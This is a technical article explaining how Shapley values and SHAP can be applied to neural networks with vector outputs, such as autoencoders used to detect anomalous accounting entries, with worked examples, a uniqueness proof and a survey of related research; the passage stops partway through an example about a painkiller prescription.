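# Explaining multi-output neural networks with Shapley values at different levels of detail

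## Shapley values and networks that return vectors

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain a model's output for a particular input. They treat the output as the total and the input's features as the players, so each feature receives a share, which may be negative. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and the name now covers a family of methods.

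The Shapley rule divides one number, which suits a credit model that returns a single probability of default. Many neural networks, however, return a vector, or list of numbers. An autoencoder, a kind of network that auditors and fraud analysts can use to find odd records, returns a reconstruction of its input, so it returns 1,000 numbers for a record of 1,000 numbers. Anyone explaining such a network with Shapley values has to decide which number to divide, which inputs to treat as players, and how much of the result to show the reader.

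### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives every subset S of the players a number, the amount its members can obtain by themselves. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on which employees S come to work. If everyone comes, the profit is v(N), and we want to know how much of it each employee deserves. We could pay each employee the increase in profit when they arrive, but that increase depends on who is already there.

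Shapley's answer is to average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For each order π, let $P_i(\pi)$ be the set of players who arrive before player i. The Shapley value of player i is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The difference in brackets is the player's marginal contribution in that order. Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i, so one can collect them and sum over sets instead:

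$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i} w_S\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),\qquad w_S=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The sum runs over every set S of players that excludes player i, and the weight $w_S$ is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In a random order, player i is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, and the binomial coefficient counts the equally likely sets of |S| players that could come before i.

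*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-player game that illustrates the weights. Players 1, 2 and 3 obtain 7, 11 and 14 on their own. Players 1 and 2 together obtain 18, players 1 and 3 obtain 21, players 2 and 3 obtain 23, and all three obtain 25. Player 1 adds 7 when arriving first, 7 when only player 2 is present (18 − 11), 7 when only player 3 is present (21 − 14), and 2 when both are present (25 − 23). The weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so player 1 receives 32/6, or about 5.33. By the same steps, player 2 receives 50/6 and player 3 receives 68/6, and the three values add up to 25.

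Why this average and not some other? The usual defence is a theorem. With the convention that an empty set of players obtains nothing, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N), with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set receives zero.
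- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, so that v(S) = u(S) + w(S) for every S, then each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the two parts.

Some accounts list only three axioms. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own version, which has no separate dummy axiom because its efficiency axiom implies it. That axiom requires the members of any set T to share exactly v(T) whenever the players outside T make no difference to any coalition. Adding one such outsider to T leaves the amount to share unchanged, so the outsider must receive zero.

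Additivity, one of the four axioms, is especially useful when a network has many outputs. If a score is the sum of several errors, explaining each error separately and adding up the explanations gives the same Shapley values as explaining the sum directly. The axioms also have a version for games that return vectors. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only rule satisfying this version is to apply the ordinary Shapley value to each output separately.

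### Autoencoders and one-hot coding

An autoencoder is a network trained to return its own input. Designers usually put a narrow layer in the middle so that the network can't simply copy every number through. The part before this layer (the encoder) compresses the input record into a few numbers, and the part after it (the decoder) rebuilds the record from them. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) built autoencoders for journal entries, the individual bookings in a company's accounts, and compressed several hundred input numbers into three. A network can only rebuild its input from so few numbers by exploiting regularities. For example, if one type of document nearly always goes to one ledger account, the compressed record doesn't need to store both separately.

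A record that breaks the regularities tends to come back altered. The reconstruction error measures by how much. For an input x with reconstruction x̂ it is

$$e(x)=\sum_j (x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 .$$

Each term is the squared error of one output component. Some authors divide the sum by the number of components, which rescales every score and every Shapley value by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of records. An analyst who uses the error as an anomaly score looks at the records with the largest errors.

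Schreyer and colleagues tested the idea on 307,457 line items from a real accounting system, into which they had planted 95 artificial anomalies. They kept only networks that caught all 95, so the networks differ in how many other entries an auditor would have to check. The method flagged 19,233 entries with the shallowest network and 482 with the deepest. Their score also included a term for how common each value was, so reconstruction error alone does not explain these results. The remaining 387 entries were not all false alarms. Across their two datasets, the unplanted entries that the deepest network flagged included postings to the wrong ledger account and shipments invoiced in an unusual currency.

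The assumption behind the score can fail, however. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs some records perfectly even though they lie arbitrarily far from all the training data. In their simplest case, two features are always equal in normal data. The network learns to reproduce points on the diagonal, and does so however far out they lie. They also report non-linear networks that reconstruct outlying points almost perfectly. Explaining the reconstruction error does not solve this problem, because a perfectly reconstructed record has no error to explain.

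Categorical data, which is common in business, creates a practical complication because networks compute with numbers. One-hot coding turns a category into numbers by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column for the actual value and 0 in the others. A field with 50 possible departments becomes 50 columns. In the two datasets Schreyer and colleagues used, coding turned six fields into 401 columns and ten fields into 576. Here, an "attribute" is a field as a person knows it, such as department, and an "encoded column" is one number in the network's input. One attribute may occupy hundreds of encoded columns.

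### An order that does not fit

A very small network is enough to show all of this at work. Each record is an order with two attributes. The amount is 0 for a small order and 1 for a large one. The department is A or B, and one-hot coding turns it into two columns, dA and dB. Someone has set the network's weights by hand, with no training, so that it computes

amount' = dB, dA' = 1 − amount, dB' = amount,

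where the prime marks a reconstructed value. In other words, the network works out the amount from the department and the department from the amount. It never reads dA at all, which costs it nothing, because dB already settles which department placed the order.

The normal records are small orders from A and large orders from B, which pass through unchanged. The record to explain is a large order from A.

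| Order | Input (amount; dA, dB) | Reconstruction | Squared errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from A | (0; 1, 0) | (0; 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Large, from B | (1; 0, 1) | (1; 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Large, from A | (1; 1, 0) | (0; 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The flagged order is unusual only in its combination of values. Half of the normal orders are large and half come from A. Schreyer and colleagues call such a record a local anomaly, while a global anomaly has a rare value in a single field. They regard local anomalies as the greater fraud risk because a person who imitates ordinary bookings tends to leave this kind of trace.

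The network returns (0; 0, 1), a small order from B, which is just as abnormal as the input, so the reconstruction should not be read as a corrected version of the order. The network also has the weakness that Bouman and Heskes describe. It reproduces (t; 1 − t, t) without error for every number t, and only the one-hot coding keeps out values of t other than 0 and 1.

### From a model to a game

A model is not yet a game. The Shapley formula needs a number for every subset of the players, whereas a network needs a value in every input column before it will return anything. SHAP closes this gap with a value function v(S), which gives the output to expect from the model when one knows only the features in S. The usual recipe takes the features in S from the record under explanation, takes the other features from a collection of reference records (the background data), runs the model on the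 resulting hybrids, and averages:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the record's own values for the features in S, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the other features, taken from a background record. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library does the same, simulating a missing feature by substituting the values that feature takes in the background dataset.

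When S is empty, v(S) is the model's average output over the background data, and this baseline is rarely zero. The Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between this record's output, f(x), and the baseline, so they depend heavily on the choice of background records.

For the flagged order, let the players be the two attributes, amount and department, with dA and dB always changing together. Let f be the total reconstruction error, which compares each hybrid record with its own reconstruction. The background data are the two normal records, weighted equally. The game is then defined by four numbers, one for each subset of the players.

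- v(none) = 0. Both attributes come from a background record, and both of those records have error 0.
- v(amount) = 1.5. The order is large. Half the time the background supplies department B, and the error is 0. The other half it supplies A, and the error is 3.
- v(department) = 1.5. The order comes from A. Half the time it is small, with error 0, and half the time it is large, with error 3.
- v(both) = 3. This is the flagged order itself.

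With two players there are two orders of arrival. If amount comes first it adds 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, and if it comes second it adds 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Hence

$$\phi_{\text{amount}}=\tfrac12(1.5-0)+\tfrac12(3-1.5)=1.5,$$

and the calculation for department is identical. The two values add up to 3, the total error minus a baseline of 0. In this case one hardly needs the formula: the two players are symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry already force an equal split.

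When both attributes are unknown, the procedure takes both values from the same background record. If it drew them independently, half of the draws would combine a large order with A or a small order with B, and v(none) would be 1.5. Each attribute would then receive only 0.75.

The phrase "knows only the features in S" can also mean different things, depending on how we fill in the unknown features. The calculation above drew the unknown department from the background data without regard to the known amount. This is called the marginal or interventional value function, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes it as the most common one. The conditional value function instead draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but, because these are hard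 to compute, offered an approximation that treats the features as independent, which is equivalent to using the marginal value function. Biccari and colleagues keep the conditional definition.

For the flagged order, the conditional rule gives v(amount) = 0, because the only large order in the background comes from B, and v(department) = 0, because the only order from A is small. With both attributes known, the error is still 3. Each attribute therefore adds 0 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, which again averages to 1.5. The two rules give the same Shapley values even though they define different games. Under the conditional rule, none of the error appears until both attributes are known. Under the marginal rule, half of it appears with either attribute alone, because half of the hybrids reproduce the anomaly. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the pair (1.5, 1.5) alone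 that the combination was the problem.

Researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They argue that an input's effect on a model is what happens when one sets that input, whereas conditioning measures what the input reveals. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. Chen and colleagues note that conditional values spread credit across correlated features even when the model does not use all of them. For example, the order network never reads dA, but conditioning on dA = 1 changes the expected value of amount' from 0.5 to 0. With the three columns as players, the conditional rule therefore gives dA part of the credit for amount'.

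*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), however, reports an objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland that the marginal rule evaluates the model on records that never occur in real data, which can inflate the values of strongly correlated features. The hybrids above are examples of such records, since the background contains no large order from A. The objection seems somewhat weaker for an anomaly detector than for a credit model, because a detector is meant to score unfamiliar combinations. It still applies, because an autoencoder's training does not control how large the error on such a record will be. The marginal rule is the more direct choice for finding out what drives a particular score, and the same survey recommends it for debugging. The survey reserves the conditional rule for questions about which features are informative in the data as they occur.

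### Levels of detail

The calculation for the flagged order divided one number, the total error, between two attributes. Both of those choices could have gone differently.

A component-level explanation gives a separate set of Shapley values for each output component. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) do this for the features with the largest reconstruction errors, computing how the other inputs pushed each feature's reconstructed value up or down. An instance-level explanation gives one set of Shapley values for one score of the whole record. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) does this for anomalies in computer networks by dividing a record's reconstruction error among the input features.

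An attribute-level explanation gives a value to each attribute rather than to each encoded column. The term comes from auditing. In *RESHAPE*, Müller, Schreyer and colleagues (2022) observe that SHAP explains an autoencoder in terms of encoded variables, which auditors often find hard to follow, and they propose a method that reports on whole attributes. Explanations by attribute or by encoded column can each be component-level or instance-level. The calculation for the flagged order was both instance-level and attribute-level.

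Here, "instance-level" means that a single score stands for the whole record. Elsewhere, the term often means only that an explanation is about one case rather than the whole model. Antwarg and colleagues use "per instance" this way, and Lundberg and Lee call such methods "local". A component-level explanation is also instance-level in this broader sense, since all its numbers concern a single record.

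The number of Shapley values a person has to read depends heavily on the level of detail. Suppose a record has 20 attributes encoded in 1,000 columns. At component level, each of the 1,000 outputs has a Shapley value for each of the 1,000 inputs, which makes 1,000,000 values. Grouping the columns into attributes on both the input and the output side reduces this to 20 × 20 = 400 values.

| | Encoded columns as units | Attributes as units |
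|---|---|---|
| Component level | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| Instance level | 1,000 | 20 |

For a model with several outputs, the SHAP library returns an array with one entry for each combination of record, input feature and output, so an analyst who passes it a raw autoencoder gets the kind of explanation in the top left cell. This array can be large even when the dataset is not unusually wide. With the six attributes and 401 columns in Schreyer and colleagues' data, a single journal entry would have 160,801 values at component level and 401 at instance level. Using attributes as units would reduce these to 36 and 6.

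## Choosing which output quantity to explain

Shapley values divide a single number among the inputs, and a network that returns a vector offers several candidates for that number. An analyst can explain one output component, explain every component separately, or compute a single number from the whole vector (a scalar target) and explain that. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) defines each of 26 explanation methods by three choices, which can be combined freely: which quantity to explain, how to remove features from the model, and how to summarise the effect of removing them. Among the methods that use Shapley values, KernelSHAP divides a model's prediction, LossSHAP divides the loss on one prediction (a measure of how wrong it is), and SAGE divides the loss over a whole dataset.

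### One calculation for each component

Suppose the network returns m numbers. The value v(S) is then a vector too, and subtracting the baseline vector from it makes v(∅) = 0. The Shapley formula looks the same as before, except that it now averages differences between vectors:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i} w_S\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)\in\mathbb{R}^m .$$

Subtraction and averaging act on each component separately, so the k-th entry of $\phi_i$ is the ordinary Shapley value of input i for output k. With n inputs and m outputs, these values form an n × m matrix. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) calls the operation that produces this matrix the Shapley transform and builds networks whose layers compute it.

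People used the component-wise calculation for years without a proof that it was the only valid choice. Biccari and colleagues proved that it is, if the four Shapley axioms are imposed directly on vectors. Efficiency then requires the players' vectors to add up to v(N) in every component, while the symmetry and dummy axioms apply to players who are interchangeable, or have no effect, in every component. The theorem excludes rules that share credit across outputs. In a network that predicts both age and metabolic risk, for example, such a rule might count part of an input's effect on predicted age towards its credit for metabolic risk.

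A short proof uses dividends. The dividend $c_T$ of a set T is the part of the payoff that arises only when all members of T are present. For a single player it is that player's own payoff, and for a pair it is whatever the two obtain together beyond the sum of their separate payoffs. In general,

$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subsetneq T}c_R,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(S)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}c_T .$$

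Here each dividend is a vector with m entries. Each set T defines a game that assigns $c_T$ to every coalition containing T and zero to every other coalition.

1. A player outside T never changes the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives that player the zero vector.
2. Any two members of T are interchangeable, because the coalition needs both. By symmetry they receive the same vector, a.
3. Efficiency requires |T| · a = $c_T$, so each member of T receives exactly $c_T/|T|$.

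The original game is the sum of these small games over all sets T. Additivity therefore gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

Each step allowed only one result, so at most one rule satisfies the axioms. The ordinary Shapley formula, applied to each component, satisfies them, so it is that rule. The attributions for one output don't depend on the other outputs, because the k-th entry of each dividend depends only on the k-th entries of v. Biccari and colleagues' proof is similar and takes one output coordinate at a time.

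Dividends also distinguish the two value functions that gave the flagged order the same Shapley values. With the marginal rule, each attribute alone has a dividend of 1.5 and the pair has 0. With the conditional rule, each attribute alone has 0 and the pair has 3, which the Shapley value splits equally between the attributes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on accepting all four axioms in vector form, as Biccari and colleagues acknowledge. One alternative is to weaken the efficiency axiom so that the players' values have to add up only for some weighted total of the outputs. Credit can then move between outputs as long as the weighted total stays correct.

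Dropping additivity also allows one output to influence the credit for another. For example, in a two-player game, we can start with the ordinary Shapley values and move an amount δ = (a − b)d of credit for output 2 from player 2 to player 1. Here a and b are the two players' separate payoffs in output 1, and d is their joint dividend in output 1. The total credit stays the same. The symmetry and dummy axioms also hold, because δ is zero if the players are interchangeable (a = b) or if one of them is a dummy (d = 0). Only additivity fails, because adding the game to itself multiplies δ by four instead of two.

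It is hard to see why an analyst would want this rule, because it can credit an input for an output that the input doesn't affect. The dummy axiom only rules out credit for inputs that affect none of the outputs. Still, Biccari and colleagues list finding a theory of joint explanations as an open problem, and their result doesn't show that every such theory would be this unattractive.

The theorem also places no restriction on scalar targets, because reducing the output vector to one number before dividing credit gives an ordinary cooperative game with a single payoff.

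### Joint and separate networks compared

Alongside the theorem, Biccari and colleagues report an experiment on 15,931 samples of blood tests and other clinical measurements. They started with 75 input variables, dropped some that were highly correlated, and trained one network to predict age, biological sex and MetSCORE, a numerical index of metabolic risk. They compared it with three networks of the same design that each predict one of these outputs. They approximated the SHAP values for all four networks with DeepExplainer, a fast method for neural networks.

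| Output | Cosine similarity of input importances | Rank correlation | Accuracy, joint network | Accuracy, separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.987 | 0.946 | R² = 0.621 | R² = 0.653 |
| MetSCORE | 0.995 | 0.900 | R² = 0.812 | R² = 0.817 |
| Sex | 0.974 | 0.864 | 94.9% correct | 95.0% correct |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of importances are proportional, and R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. The joint network took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 seconds for the three separate networks combined, but it predicted age less accurately.

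These figures show that training one network jointly, rather than training separate networks, hardly changed which inputs matter most. This is useful when deciding whether to train one network or three. The figures do not test the theorem, because both sides of the comparison explain one output at a time. The values would therefore be component-wise whatever the networks had learned.

Biccari and colleagues attribute the agreement to a stability bound they prove. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε on the data, then no Shapley value differs by more than 2ε. The bound is correct, but it depends on the largest disagreement between the two networks, which can be large even when their average accuracy is similar. If two networks' age predictions differ by up to five years, the bound still allows their Shapley values to differ by up to ten years.

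### The order network's matrix

The order network has three outputs, so it has one set of Shapley values for each. This time the players are the three encoded columns, amount, dA and dB, and the marginal rule uses the two normal orders as background data. The network returns (0; 0, 1) for the flagged order and (0.5; 0.5, 0.5) on average over the background.

Each output depends on a single input, so that input receives the full difference between the output and its average. In the flagged order, dB is 0 against an average of 0.5, so it receives −0.5 for amount' = dB. The amount is 1 against an average of 0.5, so it receives −0.5 for dA' = 1 − amount and +0.5 for dB' = amount. All other Shapley values are zero.

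| Input | amount' | dA' | dB' | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| dA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dB | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three columns headed by outputs are the component-level explanation. They show that the large amount moved the reconstructed department from A to B, and that the department moved the reconstructed amount from large to small.

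Adding up each row of such a matrix can hide an input's influence, because positive and negative values cancel. The signed sum for amount is 0, even though amount alone determines two of the three outputs. The sum is also 0 for dA, which the network never reads. By additivity, the signed sums are the correct Shapley values for the quantity amount' + dA' + dB', which equals dB + 1 and does not depend on amount.

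This cancellation happens whenever a group of outputs always adds up to a constant, as a classifier's probabilities do. Each input's Shapley values then sum to zero across the group.

### Reducing many outputs to one number

Taking absolute values before adding avoids the cancellation, so Amount scores 1 and dB scores 0.5. The Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) keeps the same ranking but narrows the gap, because squaring gives more weight to one large effect than to several small ones with the same total.

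Both summaries lose the direction of each effect, and neither satisfies efficiency. If one input raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the absolute values add up to 10 even though the output does not change. Both summaries also depend on how the outputs are encoded and scaled. Amount scores 1 instead of 0.5 only because the department occupies two output columns, which here are mirror images of each other. With a single column, the two inputs would tie. Scale matters even more when outputs have different units. In Biccari and colleagues' joint network, a typical error is about 8 years for age and about 0.11 for MetSCORE, so a plain sum of absolute Shapley values over those two outputs would mostly reflect age.

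A loss differs because it combines the outputs before Shapley values are calculated. One example is the total reconstruction error, which split evenly between amount and department in the earlier calculation. Its Shapley values satisfy efficiency, but they do not show which output went wrong and cannot be recovered from the matrix. The matrix row for dA contains only zeros, yet dA affects the reconstruction error because the error compares dA with dA'.

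Linear targets are easier to explain than others because the Shapley values of any fixed linear combination of the outputs are the same combination of the outputs' Shapley values, as Wang and colleagues prove. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, mention a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. The difference between the two outputs is the predicted effect of treatment, and subtracting one set of Shapley values from the other explains it. Anyone who has the Shapley values for every output can explain any such difference or weighted sum without running the network again.

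For classifiers, the usual target is a single output component, the one for the predicted class. The class has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise v(S) would switch from one class's probability to another's as S changes. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes this in the definition of its target, which uses the class predicted for the original record for every altered version, even those the model would classify differently.

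One must also choose the scale of the output. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input can have a large Shapley value for one logit without making that class any more likely. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities (the log-odds, if there are only two classes).

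Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds, but near 0 and 1 they barely change even when the log-odds change a lot. Suppose a two-class model starts at even odds and each of two inputs adds 4 to the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, each input's Shapley value is 4. On the probability scale, either input alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98, and both together raise it to 0.9997, so each input's Shapley value is only 0.25. Their joint dividend is about −0.46, because whichever input comes second adds only about 0.02. An analyst who reads only the probability-scale values could mistake two decisive pieces of evidence for moderate ones.

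### Outputs without named components

The components considered so far had names, such as "amount" or "age". Many networks instead return an embedding, a vector that represents an image or a record so that a later step can compare or classify it. A matrix of Shapley values for an embedding would be correct but of little use, because the embedding's individual components have no known meaning.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked whether training could give the components separate meanings. They trained 120 variational autoencoders on each of two image datasets, with a setting β that encourages each unit in the middle layer to track a different property of the image. They then used a gradient-based version of SHAP to find the pixels that drive each unit. Raising β did not reliably make the units depend on different pixels. The correlation between β and the similarity of the units' pixel maps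 was −0.15 for handwritten digits and +0.43 for simple shapes. They suggest that different properties can depend on the same pixels, since the edges of a shape reveal both its position and its size.

Their alternative is a scalar target that uses the whole embedding. For a record x with embedding f(x), they explain

$$g_x(\tilde{x})=\langle f(x),f(\tilde{x})\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde{x}),$$

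where $\tilde{x}$ is a version of x in which other values have replaced some of the features. The target measures how far the altered record's embedding still points the same way as the original. It is a linear combination of the outputs, with the original embedding supplying fixed weights, so one calculation replaces a separate one for every component. The resulting SHAP values add up to the squared length of the embedding, ‖f(x)‖², minus a baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar derive it from a similar idea for classifiers, in which each class's explanation counts in proportion to its predicted probability.

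In tests on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small colour photographs, masking the features with the highest scores moved the embedding much further than masking random features did. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that a person would find the explanation informative.

The inner product is less suitable for explaining reconstructions. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by noting that a value of zero usually marks an inactive unit, which should not count, but in a reconstruction zero is as meaningful as one. The order network returns (0; 0, 1) for the flagged order, so the inner product reduces to dB' and attributes +0.5 to the amount and 0 to both department columns. The department's effect on the reconstructed amount disappears only because a small order is coded as 0.

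Lin and colleagues object to the target on other grounds. An image's similarity to itself can fall because the altered image looks like another animal, or because it looks like noise, and the target does not distinguish these cases. They propose that the analyst choose two sets of examples: a corpus C, which the record might resemble, and a foil F for contrast. The target is

$$\gamma(\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(\tilde{x},c)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u\in F}s(\tilde{x},u),$$

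where s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. With abnormal X-rays as the corpus and normal ones as the foil, the explanation picks out the pixels that make an image look abnormal to the network.

To test this, they restored the pixels of an image in order of importance, tracked the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus's class, and measured the area under the resulting curve, where larger is better. For images from the corpus's class, with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, the contrastive target scored 0.81 on X-rays, against 0.63 for similarity to the image itself. On ImageNet photographs, the scores were 0.42 and 0.36. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the contrastive target scored slightly lower, at 0.39 against 0.40.

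Lin and colleagues also report that their target did best on every dataset when they measured changes in contrastive similarity. That result is weaker evidence, because it scores the explanations by the same quantity they were built to explain. The classifier results are better evidence, and on the whole they favour the contrastive target. Using this target requires assembling the two sets, and changing the foil changes the quantity being explained.

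### Scores for generated text

Language models raise the same problem, since their output is a sequence of words or word fragments (tokens). In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) note that the SHAP library's default method for text gives a separate set of attributions for each output token. They find this component-level explanation hard to use because the reader has to pick a token and each piece of the prompt has many scores. They compare several "scalarizers", their term for functions that turn the output into one number.

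If the model's probabilities are available, one can hold the original answer $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from an altered prompt x:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

This target is linear in the log probabilities, so averaging the token-level Shapley values gives the same result. Many commercial models return only text, so one has to generate a new answer from each altered prompt and score its similarity to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test scores such as the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings and the odds, estimated by a separate model, that the original answer implies the new one.

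In tests on summarisation and question answering, some text-only scores gave explanations close to those from the log probabilities, depending on the model and the task. But human raters saw differences in faithfulness between some scores and methods that had looked similar in the automatic tests. Agreement between two targets on an automatic measure is therefore weak evidence that they are interchangeable for a reader.

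More recent papers use a variety of payoffs. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), the players are example records placed in a prompt, and the payoff is the log-likelihood of a fixed response. When the data consist of human preferences between two answers, the payoff is the log-likelihood of a single token, the label of the preferred answer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) studies 100 adjectives, with the words of a prompt as players and the accuracy of the model's output as the payoff. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), the players are nine sources of training data, and the payoff comes from three reward models, which rate the quality of responses. The study computes a separate set of Shapley values for each reward model, in units of that model's standard deviation.

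Using log-likelihood as the target explains why the model gave a particular answer, whether right or wrong, while using accuracy or reward explains why its answers were good. An input that pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer gets a high Shapley value for log-likelihood but a low one for accuracy or reward.

### Whole images as the payoff

There is less need for a scalar when the output is an image, because a person can take in thousands of output components at a glance. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) keep the whole image as the payoff and use parts of the network as the players instead of its inputs. They remove a part by setting its output to zero, and they average its marginal contributions over sampled orders of arrival, pixel by pixel. The result, which they call a Shapley Mode, has the same shape as the output and is calculated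 with the vector-valued formula given above.

They applied the method to a network that generates faces, with 1,987 filters as players and a batch of 32 colour images as the payoff. Each filter's Shapley Mode is therefore a set of 32 images showing what the filter adds to or subtracts from every pixel. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer supplied red, green and blue.

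Studying 1,987 such sets one by one is impractical, so Dixit and colleagues grouped filters with similar contributions and switched off entire groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed ones. Removing both the eye and teeth groups produced a dark patch around the eyes. These interventions are a useful check because they show that the groups control what their Shapley Modes suggest. They also show that the network can compensate for a missing part, which an average contribution does not reveal. Because the players are filters, the method identifies which part of the network produced the hair, not which input led to it.

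Keeping every pixel takes more storage but no extra runs of the network, since each run returns the whole image. The number of runs depends on the players and the number of sampled orders. Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 specialised subnetworks, using its performance on nine tasks as scalar payoffs. With 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took just under nine days on a single A100 graphics processor.

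## Explaining each reconstructed component

Readers can't take in a reconstructed journal entry at a glance, as they can a face, so anyone explaining an autoencoder component by component has to choose which components to explain. In 2019, Antwarg and colleagues proposed choosing them by their reconstruction errors, a method later published in a journal as *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021).

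### The procedure

Take a flagged record x with reconstruction x̂.

1. Compute the error of every component and sort the components from worst to best.
2. Starting with the worst, keep the smallest number of components whose errors make up a set share of the total.
3. For each component i that remains, run Kernel SHAP with the reconstructed value $\hat{x}_i$ as the scalar target. Kernel SHAP is an approximation that runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values.
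4. Split the values by sign into inputs that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value and inputs that pulled it back.

Antwarg and colleagues chose a share of 80% by trial and error on a car maker's warranty claims. In one of their examples, five features have errors of 0.95, 0.83, 0.52, 0.43 and 0.24, totaling 2.97. A share of 50% keeps the first two features, while 80% keeps four because the first three reach only 77% of the total. Raising the share explains more of the anomaly, but each extra component requires another run of Kernel SHAP and gives the reader another list. If the errors are nearly equal, the rule filters out very little. Each component of the flagged order accounts for a third of the total error, so all three stay.

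The split in step 4 takes some care, because the sign of a Shapley value only shows whether an input raised or lowered the reconstruction. Whether that was a push in the wrong direction depends on which side of the true value the reconstruction ended up. Let $\phi_{ji}$ be the Shapley value of input j for component i. Input j contributes to the anomaly if

$$\phi_{ji}\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)<0,$$

and offsets it if the product is positive. If the reconstruction is too low, the inputs that lowered it contribute. If it is too high, the inputs that raised it do.

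In the flagged order, the true amount is 1 and the network returned 0. The column dB has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the reconstructed amount, so it contributes. The other two components work the same way:

| Component | True value | Reconstructed value | Input with a non-zero Shapley value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 1 | 0 | dB (−0.5) | contributes |
| dA | 1 | 0 | amount (−0.5) | contributes |
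| dB | 0 | 1 | amount (+0.5) | contributes |

This tells an analyst something that the even split of the total error could not: each attribute is wrong in light of the other.

### A prescription for painkillers

Antwarg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented prescription record that has ten features. A 30-year-old man with no other illnesses, who was recently in a car accident, receives a large amount of painkillers. The autoencoder reconstructs three features badly: the amount of the drug, the number of days between prescription and purchase, and the doctor's name. An analyst who saw only these errors would learn that the network had returned a much smaller amount, a later purchase and a different doctor. This would be of little help, since doctors often prescribe painkillers to young and healthy people.

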